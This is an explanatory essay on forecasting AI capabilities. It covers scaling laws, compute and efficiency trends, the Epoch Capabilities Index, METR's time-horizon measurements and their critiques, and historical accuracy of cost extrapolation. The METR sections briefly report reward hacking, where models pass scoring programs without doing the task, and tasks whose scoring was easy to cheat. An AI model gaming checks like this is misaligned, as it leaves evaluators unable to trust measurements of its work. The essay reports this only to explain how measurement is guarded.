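3. Can the forecast fail early? The chess line drawn in 1979 implied a rating of about 2150 in 1983, and the best machine reached 2200. A stalled rating would have cast doubt on the forecast 18 years before its date.

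4. Is the threshold itself a measurement? The chess champion had a rating on the same scale as the machines. Erdil's $20 trillion is an estimate of what remote workers earn, and it takes a further assumption to treat it as what customers would pay for AI that replaced them.

5. Is there a known mechanism? Faster computers explained most of the rise in chess ratings, so a forecaster could watch computing speed for signs of a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues see genuine predictive value in compute trends partly because they follow from the economics of hardware. Without a mechanism, a forecaster has no way to tell which changes in the world would bend the line.

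## What do scaling laws and compute growth predict?

Chess programmers could estimate how many rating points a faster machine would add. The nearest equivalent for language models is a scaling law, a fitted formula that links a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute.

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Better models have a lower loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%.

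### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The models had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They then fitted one formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
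- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β the extra loss from finite training.
- The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink. Doubling N, for instance, divides the first by 2^α.

The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Splitting the loss into three parts was motivated by theory, but the values of the constants come only from the data.

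Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so total compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, so ten times the compute means 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. The best-known earlier scaling law, from 2020, implied 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. The experiments behind it used the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs perform worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

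Developers had followed the earlier law, so Hoffmann and colleagues could test theirs against an existing model. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. This was a successful extrapolation, since the budget was about 190 times the largest in one of their three sets of experiments. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the new law was equivalent to having 1.75 times as much compute for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 times as much for the largest models of 2022.

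### Ten times the compute

The constants were less reliable than the advice. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published graph and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead researchers on the Chinchilla paper confirmed. The early stop also produced a confidence interval so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had done fewer than 500. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the original constants imply training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues actually used.

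With the new constants, the predicted loss for Chinchilla is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10^10)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658
= 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

Ten times the compute would pay for 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.921

The typical probability of the correct token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. It cannot exceed 16.2%, which corresponds to a loss of E. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss.

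| Constants | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 1.937 | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 2022, before rounding | 1.921 | 1.854 | 0.067 |
| 2024 re-estimate | 1.974 | 1.921 | 0.053 |

All three versions predict a small, steady improvement. But the re-estimate predicts a loss for Chinchilla that is 0.053 higher than the unrounded original does, a difference as large as the reduction the re-estimate predicts from a tenfold increase in compute.

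Predictions also depend on the choice of formula. *Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's formula with a rival on a large collection of training runs. The error of Chinchilla's formula was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The rival had half the error of Chinchilla's formula inside the range but was hardly better far outside it. But in a second version of the test, Chinchilla's formula had six times the rival's error far outside the range. A good fit to past runs is therefore weak evidence about much larger ones. Hoffmann and colleagues had seen a sign of this in their own data, where small and large models followed slightly different trends.

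### Reasoning and cheaper models

Since 2022, developers have moved away from Chinchilla's recipe because it gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which rises with the number of parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers now train small models on far more text than the recipe recommends. Under Chinchilla's formula and training budget, halving the model's size and doubling the number of training tokens would raise the predicted loss only from 1.974 to 1.979, while roughly halving the cost of running the model.

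Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, were a bigger change. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful approaches more likely. Chinchilla's formula has no term for this training or for inference, the computation a model uses while answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI used a smaller model and concentrated on the later reinforcement learning stage. Epoch AI's researchers also concluded in 2025 that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

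Scores can also rise when the same model reasons for longer. In Epoch AI's tests on competition-style mathematics, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% without extended reasoning, 47% when allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, 53% with 32,000 and 58% with 64,000. On FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems, it scored 3% or 4% at every setting. The gain depended on the problems, and nobody could have predicted either result from a formula for training loss.

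Companies are building for this kind of use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who tracks only training compute now misses a growing part of what contributes to a model's performance.

### Effective compute

Training compute is still the best-measured input. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, though the update gives no interval for this figure, and chip performance per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023. These two rates multiply to 5.2, close to the growth in compute, although they cover different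 periods. Some companies' total spending on compute has grown faster than training costs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Better methods also let developers reach the same performance with less compute. In its summary of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Epoch AI reports that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement each year (range 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). *The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches a similar figure, about threefold a year, from the falling price of using open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists both alongside a figure of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three figures are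 close, but Amodei called his a guess, and the other two measure different things.

Multiplying the growth in training compute by the gain in efficiency gives the growth in effective compute:

| Estimate | Training compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ends | 4× | 1.8× | 7× | 380× |
| Central | 5× | 2.8× | 14× | 2,800× |
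| High ends | 6× | 5.3× | 32× | 32,000× |

The two estimates are unlikely to both be wrong by this much in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a 90% range is roughly 9-fold to 23-fold a year. Most of that uncertainty comes from efficiency, and some estimates fall far outside the table. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute that any model has so far needed to reach a given score. This measures how little compute developers need to match an existing result, and matching a result may be much easier than achieving it first.

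The multiplication also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but Chinchilla's recipe cuts compute by a factor of 1.75 for small models and 4 for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress to the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The benefit of that switch depends on scale, and developers can make it only once. A steady yearly rate may therefore be an average over a few large steps, and some of the progress attributed to better methods comes from using them on larger models.

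### From loss to useful work

At the central rate, effective compute grows tenfold about every ten months. If that growth continued and the formula held, each tenfold increase would remove a third of the remaining avoidable loss. This forecast is precise and testable. Growth in compute could slow, however, if leading labs come to depend on how fast the world makes chips, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests may happen soon. Sarma and colleagues count the regularity of scaling laws, like that of compute trends, as a genuine predictive signal.

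But no scaling law gives the loss at which a model could do a particular job. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, some 850 times as much compute as Chinchilla. If a developer used all of that compute to train a model to predict text, the re-estimated formula would give a loss of 1.86, only 0.11 below Chinchilla's. A loss of 1.86 doesn't show whether the model could manage a project or find a bug in a program.

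Loss doesn't fully predict how well a model performs a task, partly because it is an average over all tokens. One wrong character can stop a program from running but barely affects the average over thousands of tokens. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls loss an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, and says this is why Hoffmann and colleagues also tested Chinchilla on such tasks.

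### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to measure performance directly. It combines benchmark scores into a single number for each model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Chess ratings use the same kind of curve, with an opponent in place of the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. Going from 140 to 150 on the index raises a model's expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

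The method can compare models that have no useful test in common. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on the competition-style problems. GPT-5 scored about 90% on the competition problems and about 26% on FrontierMath. Models between the two did moderately well on more than one of these tests, so their results show how much harder each test is than the one before it. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using scores from 41 benchmarks but not release dates or training compute.

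Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two, so a score has no meaning on its own. Differences between scores are more informative. When the index began, Epoch AI found that a 5-point increase went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used a relation like this to convert a capability forecast into task length. It forecast a task length of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

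The index reflects improvements that don't show up in training compute. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute. Scores on the index have also risen faster recently, at about 14 points a year.

Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot fully describe a model, and say they chose it mainly for simplicity. A model with a high overall score could still have a weakness that keeps it from doing a job. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into four abilities. Models have passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still lead in fluid intelligence.

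*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues, more fundamentally, that modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, as they do for IQ. A ten-point gap means the same anywhere on the index because of the formula Epoch AI chose. This weakens any argument that relies on the trend being a straight line, though it doesn't make the ranking of models arbitrary.

The index therefore only partly connects loss to useful work. It converts a capability score into expected benchmark scores, but those don't establish whether a model can do the work employers need. The best models passed 160 on the index in April 2026, and the models in Epoch AI's later office trial still fell short.

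### Newell and Simon's missing formula

Forecasters could eventually trace each step from computing speed to beating the chess champion. For language models, they can trace the first step, from compute to loss, and have rough estimates for the next few steps.

Newell and Simon had no formula for how much better the General Problem Solver would become with ten times the computing power or twice as many rules. Even someone in 1965 who knew how fast computers would be in 1985 could not have calculated what the program would do on them. A forecaster in 2026 who knew how much compute would be used to train a future model could estimate its loss, but would still have to judge what work it could do.

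## How is the length of task an AI can finish measured, and how steady is its growth?

METR's time horizon measures useful work more directly than a loss or an index score does, because its unit is the time a skilled person takes to do a task, not the time the AI takes. According to METR, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

### Timing people and scoring models

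From January 2026, METR's suite contained 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which took humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task had written instructions and a program that marked the result pass or fail. The suite consisted of 66 very short tasks, 157 from a collection called HCAST, and five machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench.

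METR measures the length of a task by paying professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. They get the same instructions as the AI and know as little about the project as a new employee or a freelancer would, so someone already familiar with the code would probably need less time. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which for one hour and four hours would be two hours. A typical task has about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians.

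A task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A better example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another fault.

The model then attempts every task six to eight times, using software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. Reviewers look for reward hacks, in which a model gets a pass from the scoring program without doing what the task asked. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

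p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- p is the predicted chance of success, and t is the length of the task.
- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%.
- β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

This is the same logistic curve used for chess ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of task length in place of an opponent's rating. Setting p to 80% gives the 80% time horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Some tasks are variations on one another, so METR groups them into families and gives each task in a large family less weight. It calculates confidence intervals by redrawing families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refitting the curve each time.

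### GPT-5 as a worked example

In August 2025 METR put the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported at the time. These two figures imply a β of about 0.815, and the rest of the curve follows:

| Length of task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
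| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, with each doubling in length multiplying the odds of failure by 1.76. An employer who wanted 80% reliability instead of 50% would have to give GPT-5 tasks less than a fifth as long. The formula would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

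Tasks of equal length differ a great deal in how hard they are for an AI. GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models that Nguyen and Fithian studied, repeated attempts by one model at one task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if only the length of the task had mattered.

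The 80% figure is also less independent than it looks, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, and cannot fit short and long tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon can fall. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) called the 80% horizon something of an afterthought and agreed that a more flexible curve would be better. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats each horizon as specific to its benchmark and describes the logistic curve as a convenient form rather than a theory of how models solve problems. In chess, by contrast, programmers knew why a faster machine would play better.

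### New tasks and a corrected formula

METR's original series showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind it took people eight hours or less, and that there were fewer and fewer tasks models couldn't complete. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was easy to cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

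The revision changed the estimated pace of progress:

| Task suite | Models included | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 tasks | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days |
| 170 tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days |
| 228 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| 170 tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | Not given |
| 228 tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | Not given |

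The new suite changed the estimates for the same models. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, and the long-run trend still uses the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

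The starting year matters even more than the tasks. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours in February 2026. METR's month-long threshold of 167 hours is then 3.8 doublings away, which would take two years at 196 days per doubling, 16 months at 131 days, and 11 months at 89 days.

METR first published an estimate of 14 hours 30 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but its fitting program contained a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR removed the penalty in March 2026, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. The error equaled about a quarter of a doubling, or five weeks of progress at 131 days per doubling.

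The ordinary uncertainty in the estimate was far larger than the mistake. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central figure literally. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, along with its warning about measurements above that level. The suite had no tasks over 30 hours, and when a model fails too few long tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half.

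### Measurements and guesses

METR directly observes whether a model passes each attempt and how long people take when they succeed. Task lengths are less certain. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. These included 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which matter most for the newest models. METR estimates the horizon from a fitted curve, then estimates the doubling time by fitting a line to those horizon estimates.

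METR checked the accuracy of its task lengths by comparing repeated attempts at the same tasks, and by comparing experts' estimates with later timings. In its analysis, 80% of single human attempts were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. These errors inflate the horizons of the best models, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, although it could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

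Accounting for failed human attempts, by contrast, raises the estimated horizons. If one person finishes a task in three hours and another gives up after eight, METR counts only the three hours, so it probably underestimates how long the task takes a typical professional. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the task lengths to account for failures and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%. If this correction and METR's 30% reduction both applied to the same model, they would roughly cancel out.

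Estimates of a model's horizon can also depend heavily on a few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), the best models had horizons of one to four hours during 2025, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. One reader replied that noise in the current measurements doesn't undermine a trend that had lasted six years and also appeared in other datasets, which is a good defence of the trend but not of any single model's score.

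When METR left out every task whose instructions and solutions were public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from the five RE-Bench problems, and Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on several of them. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considered the scores legitimate. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 10%.

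The choice of curve also matters, and can give a better model a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR refitted the curve as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better. Under the logistic curve, failure on an easy task is almost impossible, so fitting a few such failures flattens the curve and moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. Across a dozen or so reasonable methods, the estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%.

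### Why the doubling time is sturdier

Most of these errors shift the line up or down without changing its slope, and ErnestScribbler's results are consistent with this. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The 10% applies to different ways of handling human times, not to the choice of tasks, and METR's own revision had shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. ErnestScribbler also names one bias that could not be tested with the available data. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks. Suppose the time for a one-minute task is correct, but a task recorded as eight hours really takes sixteen. Going from the first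 to the second would then take 9.9 doublings instead of 8.9, and a measured doubling time of 131 days would really be about 118.

Moss (2026) claims a much larger error in the level, arguing in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Moss reasons that, among tasks of the same length, hard ones lower the horizon by more than easy ones raise it, and that METR's model leaves out this variation in difficulty. But METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so the curve should already reflect some of the effect. Most of METR's alternative methods also made the 80% horizons of recent models longer. Even if the horizons are ten times too long, Moss estimates that forecast dates would move by no more than about a year.

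Moss's other conclusion is a bigger problem for long-range forecasts. Several growth curves, including a sigmoid that has not yet begun to flatten, fit the data about equally well and diverge only in the future.

### Is every tenfold increase the same size?

METR's logarithmic plot gives a jump from 3 minutes to 30 the same height as a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two are equally large steps for an AI. They applied item-response theory, the educational-testing method on which the Epoch Capabilities Index is also based, to 26 AI models and METR's 228 tasks. They allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and they modeled how difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time using a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, instead of assuming a straight line.

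The spline relating task length to difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For the models, a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult than one that takes two minutes. Outside this range, difficulty rose almost steadily with length, so moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

They compared their method with the best version of METR's by fitting both to part of the data and predicting results on task families they had held back. Their method had a lower average error on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same curves.

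Although models passed through the flat stretch on their way to longer tasks, METR's line still seems to be a good record of rising ability, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' ability scores without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, they found that these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own converted horizons did. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. It doesn't come from the fitting method, since neither they nor METR use release dates to estimate a horizon.

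But forecasters who need a threshold can't ignore the labels. A threshold of 167 hours is meaningful only if ability converts into task length the same way above 30 hours as below, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume this. Even with ability growing at the same rate, models would reach the threshold early if month-long tasks were hardly more difficult for an AI than week-long ones, and late if the difficulty rose steeply.

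### Longer tasks and tasks that call for judgement

METR released a new version of its plot on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

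A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings, or a little over six months at that rate. But the old and new figures come from different sets of tasks, and January's revision showed that changing the tasks can change a model's horizon by half.

The open-ended tasks gave weaker results. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports some progress in evaluation design, where newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

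These grades show improvement, but two verbal ratings can't be used to calculate a doubling time or extrapolate a trend, because the distance from "borderline" to good has no numerical value. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to check.

The split between the two kinds of task probably comes partly from how AI models are trained. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded, as in much of programming and mathematics. Automatic scoring therefore makes a task easier to measure and easier to train for, so a trend in such tasks may rise faster than AI ability in general. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important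 Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on real tasks like these are far shorter.

METR had found signs of this in earlier studies. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. In other fields, time horizons also grew roughly exponentially, but their lengths differed widely. Nguyen and Fithian note that on video-understanding tasks, METR found only a weak link between how long people took and whether an AI succeeded, so a time horizon means little there.

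## How accurate has trend extrapolation been in other technologies?

METR's time horizons go back only to models released in 2019, so nobody yet knows how accurate a ten-year extrapolation of them would be. Older technologies have longer records, which researchers have used to measure how far past extrapolations missed. These measurements provide an outside view of trend extrapolation. Most of them concern unit costs, such as the inflation-adjusted price per watt of solar panels.

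### Moore's and Wright's laws

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, wrote in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Researchers now also use "Moore's law" for any cost that falls exponentially over time. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed in 1936 that costs depend on experience, falling by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The two laws are:

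Moore: cost = B × e^(−mt)
Wright: cost = B × x^(−w)

Here t is time in years, x is cumulative production, and B, m and w are constants fitted to each technology.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas, including Wright's law and Moore's law, on 62 technologies ranging from transistors to beer. Each technology had between 10 and 39 years of unbroken annual data. They fitted each formula only to data from before some past year, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

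Wright's law and Moore's law performed almost equally well because production of nearly every technology grew exponentially. Around 2010, for example, solar power production was doubling every three years and the cost of panels was falling by about 10% a year, or 27% per doubling of production. The laws disagree only if production growth changes. If it slows, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate. Similarly, a trend in AI ability plotted against release dates can't show what would happen if spending on compute stopped growing exponentially.

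Nagy and colleagues report that the square root of the logarithmic forecast error grows at a typical rate of 2.5% a year, so the error itself grows faster the further ahead one looks. From data up to 2009, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error was a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

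### What six years of data can support

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how the error should grow with the horizon and shrink with the length of the record. They model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

- y is the natural logarithm of the cost.
- μ, the drift, is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall.
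- The shocks are random and have a standard deviation of K.

In this model, costs don't return to an old trend line after a bad year. They continue from their new level. A forecaster therefore starts from the latest cost and extends the average of the last m yearly changes. The expected squared error, in units of K², is:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead. In the second bracket, τ comes from future shocks, which accumulate, and τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, which adds the same error each year. The fraction in front allows for estimating K from the same short record.

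Six annual prices give five yearly changes, so m is 5 and the fraction is 2. The formula then gives 2 × (2 + 4/5) = 5.6 for a forecast two years ahead and 2 × (10 + 100/5) = 60 for one ten years ahead. Solar panels have a K of 0.15, so the typical logarithmic error is 0.15 × √5.6 = 0.35 after two years and 0.15 × √60 = 1.16 after ten. A typical forecast would therefore miss the price by a factor of 1.4 after two years and 3.2 after ten.

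| Record | Years ahead | From shocks (τ) | From the drift (τ²/m) | Typical error in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 annual prices | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | Factor of 1.4 |
| 6 annual prices | 10 | 10 | 20 | Factor of 3.2 |
| 34 annual prices | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | Factor of 1.3 |
| 34 annual prices | 10 | 10 | 3 | Factor of 1.7 |

A longer record makes a ten-year forecast much more accurate but helps little with a two-year one. Once a forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back, error in the estimated drift, or average rate of change, becomes the largest source of forecast error. If AI progress behaves like a random walk with drift, METR's data from 2019 to 2025 cover enough years to avoid this in a forecast for 2029, but a doubling time fitted only to models since 2024 does not. Testing more models within the same two years wouldn't help much, because the average rate of a random walk depends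 only on its first and last points.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 hindcasts, each using six years of data to forecast up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon as predicted, but squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies. The likely reason is that unusually good years tend to follow one another, which the simple model doesn't account for. Doubling the squared errors raises the typical miss in the solar example to a factor of 1.7 after two years and about 5 after ten. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than predicted, but few of the records were long enough to test this.

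Faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. On a line fitted to all 53 technologies, one whose cost falls 39% a year has a K of about 0.40. With six years of data, a ten-year forecast of its cost would typically be wrong by a factor of 22. The cost should fall about 150-fold in the same period, so that error is equivalent to about six years of progress. For solar panels, whose cost falls more slowly, an error of a factor of 3.2 is equivalent to nearly 12 years. Forecasts of when a cost will pass a given level may therefore be more accurate for fast-improving technologies, even though their costs are harder to predict.

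### Technologies that left a record

These results describe technologies that somebody tracked for a long time. Nagy and colleagues included every data series they could find with at least ten years of costs and production, so a product that its makers abandoned after five years could not qualify.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and corn. This makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but they could identify the 13 only from the complete records. A forecaster with only part of a technology's record doesn't know which group it will end up in.

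Of the 53 remaining technologies, 39 were chemicals or metals. The chemical data stop abruptly because they come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, published a year before the oil crisis pushed up the price of the industry's main raw material. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis with random halves of the technologies and got similar results, so no small group of technologies drives the findings. But this test can't reveal what the full sample lacks, such as series for aircraft speed and electricity demand, both of which departed from their long-run trends around 1970.

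### Solar power

In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82. Farmer and Lafond calculated an average fall of about 10% a year since 1980, which implies a price of $0.30 in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 price at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars, so the trend forecast was about 30% too high after ten years. The forecast was good, but this was not a demanding test of the model, because its 95% range for 2023 runs from about $0.07 to $1.26.

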